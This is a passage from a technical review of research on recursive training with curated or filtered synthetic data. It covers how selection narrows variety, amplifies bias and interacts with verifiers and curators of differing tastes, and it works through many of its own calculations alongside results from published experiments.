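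The average reward rose throughout, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal. Precision rose more than in the aeroplane run. As in that run, the FID score got much worse, and the researchers attributed this mostly to the unequal classes.

They attribute the drift to the classifier's uneven confidence across classes. Suppose it gives the generated trucks 99% confidence and the generated cats 96%. The rewards then differ by 0.45, and one round of large-K picking raises the odds of a truck over a cat by 57% (own arithmetic). The gap would shrink in later rounds, as the classifier's confidence in the surviving pictures of both classes approaches 100%. So the exact theory predicts a lopsided mix, not necessarily a takeover by one class, and the mix depends on how many easily recognised pictures of each class the first model generated.

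This is the paper's best experimental evidence that picking can unintentionally remove variety. The picking was done by a classifier, but I expect a similar effect with human curators, because some subjects and styles more easily meet standards like "the clearest picture" or "the best-written answer". We can't tell from this experiment how large the effect would be with people.

### Bias amplification in loops

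Researchers had already found that loops can amplify imbalances without human picking. They usually call this bias amplification, where bias is a systematic tilt toward one group, class or viewpoint. The earlier paper *Data Feedback Loops* studied systems that record their interactions with a model and later use the records as training data. It found that how much bias is amplified depends closely on whether the model's outputs behave like samples from its training distribution. If they do, each round roughly copies the balance of the round before. Curated outputs fail this condition by design, because they differ systematically from what the model generates overall.

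In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained successive image generators on their predecessors' outputs, and successive classifiers on labels from earlier classifiers. For CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, they used a separate classifier to label the generated faces by gender. The minoritised group's share eventually fell to 0%. No curator selected the images, so ordinary errors in fitting and sampling were enough to erase the group.

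It was hard to predict which group would survive. In a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, the images converged on something like an 8, which favoured the class of higher digits but hardly changed the balance between the two colour groups. In a dataset of coloured house numbers, one combination of class and group came to fill 60% of each training batch. With FairFace, a dataset the researchers chose for its balance of race and gender, the images deteriorated but stayed balanced.

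Wyllie and colleagues also tested selection as a remedy. They drew more samples than each batch needed, usually 25% more, and chose among them to bring each combination of label and group as close as possible to an equal share. In the loops that retrained only the classifiers, this reduced unfairness on three of the four datasets. It failed on FairFace because the first generator didn't produce adequate samples of most racial groups to select from.

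The most detailed evidence for language models comes from *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). "Performative" means that a model's behaviour changes the data it later receives. If the model serves one group of users badly, that group uses it less and contributes fewer prompts. The researchers simulated this with US political news. A model continued articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, and its continuations became the next round's training data. Left-leaning articles were the disadvantaged group, and their share of the prompts fell from 40% to 22% over three rounds.

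The researchers then asked each model to continue 1,000 articles, half from each side, and used a classifier to label the political lean of each continuation. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the right-leaning share rose from 56% to 71% when each round fine-tuned the previous round's model. It rose only to 60% when the researchers replaced the generated text with human-written articles in the same changing proportions. By these figures, most of the increase came from training on generated text rather than from the shift in prompts. The gap was smaller when each round started again from the base model, with final shares of 65% for generated text and 61% for human text.

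Another comparison suggests that the shrinking group was not the main cause. With Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58% to 74% when the disadvantaged group shrank, and to 75% when the group's share stayed fixed. These experiments are short and rely on a classifier to measure political slant. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* describes a similar pattern in GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, which became more right-leaning with every training cycle. This happened even when the researchers kept model collapse under control, so a model can become less balanced while still writing well.

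A gap between groups can also narrow because the model is getting worse. In a mathematics task, Wang and colleagues found that the difference in accuracy between easy and hard problems shrank over the rounds, partly because overall accuracy fell.

Selection doesn't always add bias, as one of their smaller experiments shows. They ran the news loop with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and ranked the outputs only by coherence. The right-leaning share started at 63% and ended between 61% and 65%, depending on the set-up, while text quality improved. Coherence may have had little to do with political slant in these outputs, whereas confidence varied with class in the CIFAR-10 run. DPO also trains on the losing outputs, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a loop that trains only on the winners.

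### Whether curators asked for the narrowing

A model that generates mostly the kind of output people keep choosing is giving them what they want, provided that the reward covers everything they value and the missing outputs are mistakes, such as wrong dates or illegible digits. If a question has one correct answer, a model that always gives it has lost nothing useful. Narrowing within each prompt also leaves variety across prompts, so a person who gets the same style of castle every time can still ask for a bridge.

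But the reward in this theory scores each output on its own, so it can't measure the variety of a set. A designer may want four different logos to choose from and still pick only one. Her pick records which logo she liked, but not that she valued having the other three. If every designer behaves this way, the loop can remove the variety they all wanted, even though each pick was sincere.

The loop also counts the same preference again in every round, so the defence that curators wanted the result is weaker after ten rounds than after one. In the Gaussian example, one round of picking has the same effect on the model as a Bayesian update on one noisy measurement of the ideal output, and nine rounds have the effect of nine independent measurements, even though the curators may have had nothing new to express after the first. Someone who picks style A over style B 60% of the time has a mild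 preference, which a model that generated A 60% of the time would reflect well. If the model starts with equal shares of A and B and curators pick from a large number of outputs (large K), it generates A 60% of the time after one round and about 98% of the time after ten (own arithmetic).

The reply is even weaker when the people who bear the loss are not the people who pick. Ferbach and colleagues point to Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a dataset of generated images with human ratings. According to its documentation, the raters came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A reward model trained on those ratings then selected images for the LAION-Aesthetics datasets, so the tastes of a small group could influence models that many other people use. The reply can also fail when models train on each other's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires*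 found that more curation can reduce alignment in that setting.

Even if curators get exactly what they wanted, the narrowing may become a problem if their taste later changes. Suppose nine rounds have cut the Gaussian model's variance to a tenth of the original, and curators then come to prefer a different value, with the same tolerance as before. The narrowed model needs ten rounds to move halfway to the new favourite, whereas a model with the original variance would need one (own arithmetic). This calculation assumes unlimited samples. With a finite number, the narrowed model might not generate anything close enough to the new favourite for curators to pick.

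## The case that filtering keeps synthetic data usable

Losing variety matters less when some outputs are wrong. A developer who wants a model to solve arithmetic problems can check for wrong answers and discard them before retraining. A verifier is the person, test or model that accepts or rejects each output without changing it. An annotator who throws out garbled summaries is a verifier, and so is a set of tests that a program must pass. Several research groups argue that a verifier can prevent the degradation seen in uncurated loops, even if it makes mistakes.

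### What rejection does to the training data

Let a(x) be the probability that the verifier accepts output x. If the developer trains only on accepted outputs and the next model fits them perfectly, then

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × a(x) / (average of a over the current model's outputs).

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then 82% of the accepted answers are right, and a second round raises this to 93% (own arithmetic). A perfect verifier would raise it to 100% in one round.

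This is the update for large-K picking with a(x) in place of exp(r(x)), but a(x) varies differently between outputs. Exact ties are rare when curators pick by taste, but a test with a right answer accepts every correct output, so all correct outputs tie and keep their original proportions relative to one another. Once the model makes no errors, further filtering changes nothing. A verifier can also reject every output, whereas a curator shown four bad pictures still has to pick one.

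A real verifier may make more mistakes on some kinds of output than on others, though, and this affects the loop in the same way as a preference would. Suppose a model writes correct solutions in two styles equally often, and the verifier accepts 95% of one style but only 80% of the other because of its unusual notation. After ten rounds, the first style makes up about 85% of the correct solutions (own arithmetic).

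### How many errors a filter can let through

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a verifier needs to be in a simple classification task. The examples come from two overlapping bell curves in many dimensions, one for each class. A generator labels them and gets a fraction p wrong. The verifier keeps each correct label with probability φ and each wrong label with probability ψ, and a linear classifier trains on what remains. With unlimited data, the outcome depends on a breakdown point:

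p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

The new classifier agrees with the best possible classifier on every test example if p is below p*, but gets every example wrong if p is above p*, because it has learned the two labels in reverse. Rearranging the formula shows that p is below p* exactly when correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data. Without a filter, p* is 50%. The verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75% (own arithmetic).

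The switch from perfect to useless is so sharp because the theory assumes unlimited data and treats errors as random noise on the labels. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that errors in synthetic data mostly come from the model's own inaccuracy. If a model always gets the same kind of example wrong, correct labels on other examples won't correct the mistake.

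Feng and colleagues also tested filtering on a harder problem, predicting the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). They trained a small transformer on 200,000 solved examples and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 1% of the true answer. The transformer's ordinary prediction was correct 20.2% of the time. When it generated 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was correct only 19.2% of the time. The model often generated a correct answer, but its own probabilities were a poor way to select it.

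They then trained new transformers on up to 10 million of these predictions. Without a filter, the new model was worse than the original, even with 50 times as much data. A perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. The researchers also tried verifiers that kept every right answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. The new model began to beat the original at a p* of around 0.65. At that point, the verifier let through about 54% of the wrong answers, and only about a third of the training set was right (own arithmetic).

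This is less strict than the theorem, which would require a p* of about 0.8 for a generator that is wrong 80% of the time. The likely reason is that many of the "wrong" predictions were close enough to be useful, unlike flipped labels. About two thirds of the original model's predictions were within 2% of the true answer.

Their third test used news summaries. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a large set of articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. One verifier scored each generated summary by its word overlap with the human one. Training on the top-scoring eighth gave better results than training on all the human summaries. But this verifier needed a human summary of every article, so the method didn't save any human writing.

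More surprisingly, Llama 3 was a worse verifier than Llama 2, even though it wrote better summaries. Keeping the summaries that Llama 3 rated most probable worked about as well as keeping a random sample, while selecting by Llama 2's own ratings worked better. Feng and colleagues recommend estimating p* before training, since it tracked the final results in all their experiments.

### When the model never finds the right answer

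A filter can't keep a correct answer that the model never generates. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) therefore add a weak labeller, an outside source whose answers may be mostly wrong. In each round, the model answers every prompt k times, and an error-free check keeps a correct answer if there is one. The prompts that the model failed go to the labeller, which gets at least a fraction β of them right. All the labeller's answers go unchecked into the training set, with a fixed total weight α, alongside the accepted model answers and everything from earlier rounds.

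Their main theorem covers a set of |P| prompts and a target error rate ε. The model reaches the target after T rounds if

T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1 and k ≥ (2 ln T + ln |P|)/β,

with a probability of at least 1 − 1/T. Suppose the labeller is right only 10% of the time, there are 7,000 prompts, and the target is 5% errors. With α = 0.05, the theorem asks for 58 rounds and 170 answers per prompt in each round (own arithmetic).

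The proof relies on the number of failed prompts falling each round. The labeller answers at least a fraction β of them correctly, so at most a fraction 1 − β remain. Once a prompt has a correct answer in the training set, the next model gives that answer often enough for k attempts to find it. The check then keeps it, and correct copies build up until they far outnumber the wrong ones.

The labeller can be very inaccurate, as long as it is sometimes right about the prompts that remain. Being right gets harder as the easy prompts drop out, although people might manage it by correcting the model's near misses. The theorem also assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly, including answers that carry almost no weight. It covers only the prompts in the training set.

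Amin and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for five rounds on either 7,000 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset or 374 short Python tasks from the MBPP dataset. The table shows the share of problems solved. "New" means test problems. The columns with a number of tries refer to training problems, which count as solved if any try succeeds.

| Training data | Maths, new | Maths, 1 try | Maths, 8 tries | Python, new | Python, 1 try | Python, 32 tries |
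|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9% | 21.0% | 62.6% | 27.4% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| Human solutions (one round) | 36.9% | 37.0% | 74.4% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 99.7% |
| Unfiltered outputs | 15.3% | 13.9% | 39.3% | 19.4% | 22.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered outputs | 37.1% | 49.7% | 72.8% | 32.0% | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| Filtered outputs and weak labeller | 44.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% | 32.8% | 69.0% | 84.0% |

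On new maths problems, filtered outputs worked as well as human-written solutions, while unfiltered outputs made the model worse than it was at the start. The weak labeller added another 7.5 percentage points. On new Python tasks it made little difference, possibly because there were so few tasks to train on.

The labeller in these experiments was the original Gemma model rather than a person. It had a fixed budget of extra attempts, which the researchers spent on problems the current model had failed. For the results in the table, they also passed on the correct answers whenever these attempts found any. A version that mixed right and wrong answers equally still reached 43.8% on new maths problems. These are good results for the method, but they don't show how much unreliable human answers would help.

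### Whether protecting accuracy protects diversity

The columns with several tries offer a partial test, and on the Python tasks filtering clearly prevented a loss. Training on unfiltered outputs cut the share of problems solved within 32 tries from 69.8% to 39.6%, while training on filtered outputs left it at 69.0%.

But it hardly changed how many tasks the model could solve at least once. Most of the improvement was in consistency. On the tasks that the model solved within 32 tries, its success rate per try rose from about 33% to about 91% (calculated here by dividing the one-try share by the 32-try share). In maths, the share solved within eight tries rose from 62.6% to 72.8%. Some of that rise may also come from consistency, since a model that solves a problem one time in fifty will often fail to solve it in eight tries.

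These scores don't measure how many different correct answers a model can give. A model that has learned one solution to each problem can score as well as one that has learned ten. The logic-expression loop of Briesch and colleagues tests variety more directly, and its outputs stayed correct while becoming less diverse.

In theory, a perfect filter scores all correct answers equally, but their shares of the output still drift by chance, so rare correct answers can disappear. Accuracy and diversity therefore need separate checks.

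### When discarding data helps

Filtering also leaves less data to train on. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, study when filtering helps despite this loss. They again use a linear classifier with a generator and a verifier, but the verifier can also select examples by difficulty. A hard example is one close to the verifier's boundary between the two classes.

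One of their theorems assumes a nearly perfect verifier and compares rules that keep the same fraction of a very large dataset. The best rule keeps the hardest examples if the generator's labels are also nearly perfect, and the easiest if the generator is poor. Hard examples show most precisely where the boundary lies, but a poor generator is most likely to mislabel them.

Simulations tested a rule that keeps only the hardest examples, varying the share of data it retained. Discarding most of the data helped only when data were plentiful and the generator was strong. In the other three settings, where data were scarce, the generator was poor, or both, keeping everything gave the lowest error. These results are a reason not to select for difficulty by default, but they aren't evidence against rejecting wrong answers.

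An experiment with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, followed the same pattern. The researchers trained an image classifier, then used it both to label images and to choose which to keep. Keeping easy images worked better when the classifier was first trained on 160,000 examples, while keeping hard ones worked better with 1.2 million. The researchers also retrained the classifier repeatedly on its own labels. Accuracy fell when they used all the images but held steady when they kept only hard examples whose labels passed the check in each round.

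Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to explain conflicting results from language models on AIME, a mathematics competition. In results they collected from other papers, a model trained on 1,000 selected examples scored 56.7%, while one trained on the full set of 59,000 scored 53.3%. On the hardest questions, scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They argue that the model was already strong on most questions but weak on the hardest ones. That is plausible, but the million examples came from a different dataset, so quantity may not be the only cause of the improvement.

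### Where the loop ends when the verifier is biased

Feng and colleagues study a single round of filtering, and Amin and colleagues assume an error-free check. Yi and colleagues study an imperfect verifier that filters every round. In the simplest version of their analysis, a developer estimates the mean of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The first estimate is the average of n₀ real measurements, which has an expected squared error of σ²/n₀. The developer then draws synthetic values from a bell curve centered on that estimate. The verifier accepts only values within a fixed interval that contains the true mean, and the average of the n₁ accepted values becomes the new estimate.

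After one round, the expected squared error, divided by σ², is approximately

m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀.

The quantities m₁, m₂ and m₃ describe the bell curve around the true mean after it is cut off at the ends of the verifier's interval. m₁ is how far the cut moves the average, in units of σ, m₂ is the fraction of the variance that remains, and m₃ measures how lopsided the result is. If the interval is centred on the truth, m₁ and m₃ are zero, and with many synthetic values the squared error falls to m₂² times its original size. One round then removes about 92% of the squared error if the interval extends one standard deviation each way, and about 40% if it extends two (own arithmetic).

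The gain is much smaller if the verifier is biased. If the interval still extends one standard deviation each way but its centre is 0.1σ from the truth, then with 100 real measurements and unlimited synthetic values, the squared error falls to about 59% of the original after one round. It then rises to 84% after two rounds and 95% after three, and ends at 100%. A verifier that improves a weak model can also harm a better one. With 1,000 real measurements, the same verifier raises the squared error about fivefold in the first round and tenfold in the end (own arithmetic).

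Yi and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from several inputs. The verifier accepts a data point if it is close enough to what the verifier's own central estimate predicts. As the number of accepted samples per round grows without limit, the model converges to that central estimate, whatever the original data were. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the estimate the model converges to. They also consider, in the one-dimensional case, a verifier that rejects values only for being too high. The estimate then doesn't converge and eventually falls below any given value.

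Researchers tested the theory on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. A generator trained on only 500 of them produced new images, and a verifier trained on all 60,000 scored how real each one looked. The researchers kept the top 10% of each digit rather than the top 10% overall, because digits that were easy to generate would otherwise have dominated the training set. Quality collapsed without the filter, but with it, the best version of the generator had an FID score of 21.17 (lower is better) after 40 rounds, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all the real images.

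The negative ELBO, a second measure, showed the reversal that the theory predicts. It is a loss based on how well a model accounts for real test images, so it penalises a model for missing some of them. It improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds, then worsened to about 111 by round 50, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. FID kept improving in the later rounds, so the digits became sharper while the model accounted for real handwriting less well. Yi and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to the verifier, which rejected too many of the digits that were hard to generate.

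They also ran 15 rounds of news summarisation with SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. As in one of the tests by Feng and colleagues, the filter compared each summary with a human-written one. With filtering, scores rose at first and then levelled off. Without it, scores fluctuated around their starting level but didn't collapse, so this is weaker evidence that filtering prevents collapse.

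### Whether the gains stop at what the verifier knows

One objection to filtering is that it only moves knowledge from the verifier to the model, so improvement has to stop once the model has absorbed it. Yi and colleagues' theorem and digit experiments support this. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains and sometimes made the generator worse. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 more synthetic images each round changed how fast the negative ELBO improved but had little effect on its final value. When the generator had already trained on all 60,000 real images, filtering brought no improvement, though it still prevented the collapse.

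Two results seem to contradict the reply. Llama 2 improved by training on summaries it had selected itself, without an outside verifier. But Feng and colleagues point out that the selection drew on many articles the model hadn't trained on, which gave it new human text to learn from. In the ImageNet loop, which added no new images, a classifier that checked its own labels maintained its performance but didn't improve.

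In the other result, Gemma did better on new maths problems with filtering and a weak labeller than with human-written solutions. This shows that the limit can be far away when an exact test exists, but it doesn't refute the reply either, because the filter used the correct final answers. With such a test, the model may run out of problems it can solve even occasionally before reaching that limit, as Gemma's flat 32-try score on the Python tasks suggests.

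A loop that keeps receiving correct data may not need a verifier. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) study classifiers trained on a mix of correct labels and labels from earlier classifiers, with no indication of which are which. The standard method, which chooses the classifier with the fewest errors on all the data so far, can stop improving once more than half of each round's labels are synthetic. But they construct other algorithms that still converge to the right answer if computation is unlimited.

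The reply matters most for essays, pictures and summaries, where no exact test exists. The verifier has to be a person or a model with some bias, and repeated filtering moves the generator toward that bias even if the first few rounds do improve its output. A developer who measures only what the verifier rewards could easily fail to notice when further rounds start to do harm, as the digit experiment shows.

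## The case that curators with different tastes preserve variety

The results on narrowing assume that all curators reward the same things, but in practice one person may pick a watercolour and another a photograph. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, argue that such disagreement can stop the loop from collapsing, even without fresh human data. Two tastes can indeed preserve two kinds of output, but the kind a minority prefers can still disappear, and the outputs each group likes still become less varied.

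### One taste for each pick

Their model has two groups of curators with reward functions r₁ and r₂. Each pick uses r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise, and the same reward applies to all K candidates in that pick. The number q can represent the relative size of the groups, or how much influence a developer decides to give each. For example, q = 0.3 if 30% of picks come from people who like watercolours best, whose reward is r₁, and 70% from people who like photographs best.

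Write w₁ and w₂ for the exponentials of the two rewards. With large K and a perfect fit, the next model is

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × [q × w₁(x)/(average of w₁) + (1 − q) × w₂(x)/(average of w₂)].

The bracket is a weighted average of the multipliers that each reward would produce alone.

Dividing by each group's own average protects rare favourites. When the model makes few watercolours, their fans see little they like, so the average of w₁ is low and each watercolour gets a large boost. The boost shrinks as watercolours become common. If neither group ever picked the other's favourites, watercolours would make up 30% of the picks after one round and stay there.

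Now suppose each group likes its own favourites 3 units more than the other group's, and so picks them about 20 times as often. Watercolours that start at 1% of the output rise to 5%, 16%, 24% and 27% over four rounds. If they start at 90%, they fall to 52%, 32% and 29% over three rounds. Both runs settle at 28% (own arithmetic).

Pictures disappear if neither group likes them much. Falahati and colleagues count an output as a favourite if its reward is within a tolerance ε of the group's maximum. For all other outputs, they assume the bracket stays below some fixed number less than 1, so the share of those outputs shrinks by at least that factor every round. In the example, a blurry picture that both groups rate 3 units below their favourites keeps about a tenth of its share each round once the split has settled (own arithmetic).

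### How close the split comes to q

The watercolour share falls short of 30% because each group sometimes picks the other's favourites, which Falahati and colleagues call leakage. Let Δ₁ be the reward gap that watercolour fans see between their own favourites and the photographs, and Δ₂ the gap that photograph fans see. The leakage factors are

κ₁ = exp(−(Δ₁ − 2ε)) and κ₂ = exp(−(Δ₂ − 2ε)).

According to their Lemma 4, if the watercolour share converges and other content vanishes, the final share lies between (q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂), cut off at 0% and 100%. As the gaps grow, both bounds approach q.

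The table gives these limits for q = 0.3 and a tolerance of 0.1, with the same gap for both groups. The last column gives the exact final share in the simplest case, where each group likes all its favourites equally and there is no other content. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Reward gap | Range allowed by Lemma 4 | Exact share in the simplest case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0–100% | 0% |
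| 1 | 0–54% | 7% |
| 2 | 16–36% | 24% |
| 3 | 25–32% | 28% |
| 5 | 29–30% | 30% |

With gaps of 1, the lower limit is zero, so the lemma no longer rules out watercolours disappearing. In the simplest case they survive at 7%, but they die out if the gap is below about 0.85. The favourites of a minority with share q survive in this case only if curators prefer their own favourites by a ratio of more than (1 − q)/q. That ratio is 2.3 for a 30% minority and 9 for a 10% minority (own arithmetic), so mild disagreement doesn't protect a small group.

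### Why the choice set has to be large

The theory also assumes that K is large. One round can multiply an output's share by at most K. Watercolour fans make only a fraction q of the picks, so a rare watercolour's share grows by a factor of at most about qK per round, even if nobody picks the other group's favourites. If qK is less than 1, watercolours die out.

For q = 0.3 and no crossing over, watercolours disappear with two candidates per pick, settle at 12% with four and reach 29% with ten. With two equal groups and two candidates per pick, the split drifts by chance because nothing pulls it back toward 50% (own arithmetic). With four candidates per pick, as in Midjourney, the images a group prefers would eventually disappear if that group made fewer than a quarter of the picks.

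Falahati and colleagues show that for finite K, the error in the large-K formula shrinks roughly as √(ln K/K), and they note that the result about other content needs a separate assumption. They simulated choice sets of 16 to 1,024 outputs and found nearly identical results from 256 upward. But people rarely compare even 16 outputs at once, so the simulations leave out the smaller sets that matter most for human selection.

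### The loop as a bargain

Falahati and colleagues interpret the final split as a fair compromise, using the bargaining problem from economics. Two parties must agree on an outcome, and each has a disagreement point, the utility it gets if they don't. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points. A weighted version raises the gains to the powers q and 1 − q, which gives one party more influence.

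Here a group's utility is its average reward, and its disagreement point is what it would get if the model produced only the other group's favourites. If a fraction α of the output is watercolours, watercolour fans gain in proportion to α and photograph fans in proportion to 1 − α. The weighted product of these gains is proportional to α^q × (1 − α)^(1−q), which is highest at α = q.

This calculation doesn't involve the loop, so the loop reaches the bargaining solution only if its split ends at exactly q. The paper shows that it does under the extra conditions that each group likes all its favourites equally and the gaps are so large that leakage vanishes. With gaps of 3, the loop ends at 28% instead of 30%. The result also doesn't establish whether q is fair. If q reflects who makes the most picks, the most active users get the most bargaining power, and a hostile group would get its share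 too.

A different version of the bargain doesn't need large gaps. The large-K update has the same form as the expectation–maximisation algorithm, a standard statistical method, for estimating the proportions of a mixture. It follows that no round lowers the quantity

(average of w₁)^q × (average of w₂)^(1−q),

and, with a finite number of kinds of output that all have positive probability at the start, the loop approaches its maximum (own derivation). This is also a weighted Nash product, with utility measured by exp(r) and disagreement points of zero. It covers every mixture the model can produce, including ones with content that is neither group's favourite.

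### When a compromise takes over

That wider bargain can end with no variety. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and never pick each other's favourites, but the model also makes photographs that look painted, which each group picks 60% as often as its own favourites. An even split between watercolours and photographs gives both groups an average weight of 0.5, for a product of 0.25. If the model makes only painted-looking photographs, both averages are 0.6 and the product is 0.36, so the process converges on this compromise. The odds of a painted-looking photograph grow by 20% per round, which takes these images from 1% of the output to half in about 25 rounds and eventually to all of it (own arithmetic).

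Falahati and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that picking never reinforces content outside the two sets of favourites. They acknowledge in their appendix that a compromise can break this assumption, and recommend treating it as a further group of outputs in the analysis. That describes the situation correctly, but the compromise can still displace both sets of favourites. It will do so if the two groups of curators are equal in size, never pick each other's favourites, and both pick the compromise more than half as often as their own favourites (own arithmetic).

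Both groups may well be happy with this outcome, since they now get something they like fairly well every time, whereas before they got their favourite half the time. But the loop has then produced agreement while reducing variety.

### Variety within each group

Even when no compromise takes over, the loop still reduces variety within each group's favourites. Photograph fans rarely pick any watercolour, so the people who like watercolours decide almost entirely which ones are selected. If those people slightly prefer seascapes, seascapes gradually displace the other watercolours, just as they would under a single reward.

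With two tastes and no exact ties, the model produces at most two kinds of output in the limit, and with ten tastes at most ten (own derivation). If it ends with 28% of one watercolour and 72% of one photograph, two random outputs have about a 60% chance of being the same kind (own arithmetic), compared with 100% under a single taste with one favourite.

The paper's theorem on diversity concerns reward variance, so it can hold despite this loss. It guarantees a variance of at least a(1 − a)(Δ − 2ε)², where a is the final share of one group's favourites. For a 28% share and gaps of 3, this minimum is about 1.6 (own arithmetic), even if the model can make only two pictures.

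### What the simulations found

The simplest simulation used points in a plane, with rewards that fell with the squared distance from (2, 2) or (8, 8). In each of 50 rounds, Falahati and colleagues picked 500 points using choice sets of 100, then refitted the model. With q = 0.5, the points stayed near both centres and the reward variances stayed well above zero, but with only one reward, the points gathered at a single centre. They fitted one Gaussian cluster in the early rounds and two from round 10 onward, so the model had the number of clusters that the theory predicts. In further runs with q between 0.1 and 0.9, the clusters' shares closely followed q.

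The two clusters merged into a compromise when the team moved the centres to within about 2 of each other. The large-K formula predicts the merger at a distance of √2 (about 1.4) if the rewards enter the picking rule unscaled (own arithmetic). The simulation therefore shows the same kind of takeover as the painted-looking photographs.

Other runs applied the large-K formula directly. At a distance of 2 with q = 0.1, the final share was 9.0%, between the calculated limits of 8.2% and 10.2%. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how fast other content disappears. In its text, the rate rises about tenfold as the distance grows from 2 to 8, but in its table the rate is almost constant.

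The image experiment followed the CIFAR-10 set-up of Ferbach and colleagues and ran for 25 rounds, with each reward favouring one class. The team measured variety by the entropy of the class proportions, which is zero if every image belongs to one class and 2.30 if all ten are equally common. Entropy was 0.03 with one reward, 1.10 with two equally weighted rewards and 1.69 with five. The FID score improved from 100.0 with one reward to 77.6 with two and 35.9 with five, though much of that improvement may simply reflect more even class proportions.

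Unequal weights gave a much worse result. The next table compares the measured entropy with the entropy calculated for this report for a model that splits its images between the two favoured classes in the proportions q and 1 − q.

| q | Measured entropy | Entropy of an exact q split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

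At q = 0.3, almost all the model's outputs belonged to one class, although the theory predicts a share near 30% for the other if the tastes are well separated. Falahati and colleagues describe this as partial collapse toward the dominant preference. A small choice set could explain it. If K were 3, the minority's favourite class would disappear at q = 0.3, where qK is 0.9, but survive at q = 0.4, where qK is 1.2 (own arithmetic). This is only a guess, because the paper doesn't give K for these runs. Either way, the experiment supports the claim when tastes are evenly balanced and counts against it when one taste is in the minority.

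They also replaced the class rewards with three programs that predict how people would rate a picture: PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION Aesthetic Score. FID ended at roughly 60 to 72 with one program, 52 to 58 with two and 44 with all three. When the mix left out the aesthetic score, the variance of that score fell about as far as with a single program. Combining programs thus preserved variety mainly in the qualities those programs scored.

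In the first of two experiments with text, a small GPT-2-style model trained for 20 rounds on texts picked by two groups that preferred different lengths. The further apart the preferred lengths were, the more varied in length the model's outputs remained.

The second used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba, with one reward for helpfulness and another for safety. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 continuations and trained on the selected ones. Selecting for either reward alone made the outputs worse on the other. An equal mix kept both helpfulness and safety competitive. It also kept the share of distinct word pairs, a rough measure of varied wording, near 0.60, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 under a single reward. This is encouraging for practice, but the theorem assumes that different outputs score highest on each reward, and here the same reply could score highest on both.

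### When the owner and the public pick in turn

Disagreement reduces variety if every output has to satisfy both groups. An earlier paper by the same team, *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025), studies a loop in which a model's owner picks training data, the new model generates outputs, and the public picks which of those to share. The shared outputs then join the pool the owner picks from next.

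If the owner and the public share some favourites, only those survive. If they share none, Falahati and colleagues conclude that the owner's favourites survive and the public chooses among them. A company that wants inoffensive pictures and a public that wants striking ones would end up with the most striking of the inoffensive pictures.

This result differs from the later model's because the effects of successive filters multiply. With two separate groups of pickers, a watercolour survives if one group likes it enough, but when the owner and the public pick in turn, a picture that either strongly dislikes loses most of its share.

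The owner's advantage depends on how the public's picks return to training. By this report's own calculation, if each round's training data passed through both filters, selection with large K would favour the outputs with the highest sum of the two rewards, regardless of who picked first, and a public with strong preferences could outweigh the owner. But in the paper's simplified equations, the next model trains directly on the owner's picks, which gives the owner a built-in advantage.

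Simulations gave mixed support. In one, the model generated points in a plane, and the owner and the public preferred points in separate circles. The owner's satisfaction stayed high while the public's remained limited. In another, GPT-2 generated text, and the owner and the public preferred different lengths. The outputs settled at around four words. The paper's text gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words, but a figure caption gives it as three to four, so it is unclear whether the outputs matched the owner's preference.

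The best-known result of the paper is an impossibility theorem. When the owner and the public have different favourites, the loop can't have all three of these properties:

- Some of each side's exclusive favourites survive.
- Swapping the two sides' preferences doesn't change the outcome.
- The outcome doesn't depend on the first model.

The theorem's wording covers every repeated mechanism built on Bradley–Terry picks, which seems too broad. Suppose two groups have different rewards, and each reward is used for half of all picks. Their preferences are equally strong, each group has a single favourite, and there is no good compromise. With large K, this report calculates that the model ends with equal shares of the two favourites from any starting point that includes both. This outcome has all three properties, so the theorem is better read as a result about curators who pick in turn.

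### When disagreement is only noise

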